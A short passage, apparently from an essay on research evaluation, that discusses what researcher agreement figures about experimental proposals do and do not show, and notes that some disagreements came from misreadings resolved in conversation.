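These figures measure agreement, and researchers can agree on a bad idea, as the history of neural networks shows. The proposals also described experiments, not theoretical critiques. Critiques may be easier to judge because a reader can check a proof, or harder because the reader must also guess whether its assumptions matter. Still, researchers probably can't reliably pick out the important critiques on a first reading. Some of the disagreement was about whether a technique would work, but some arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, and a conversation resolved it.
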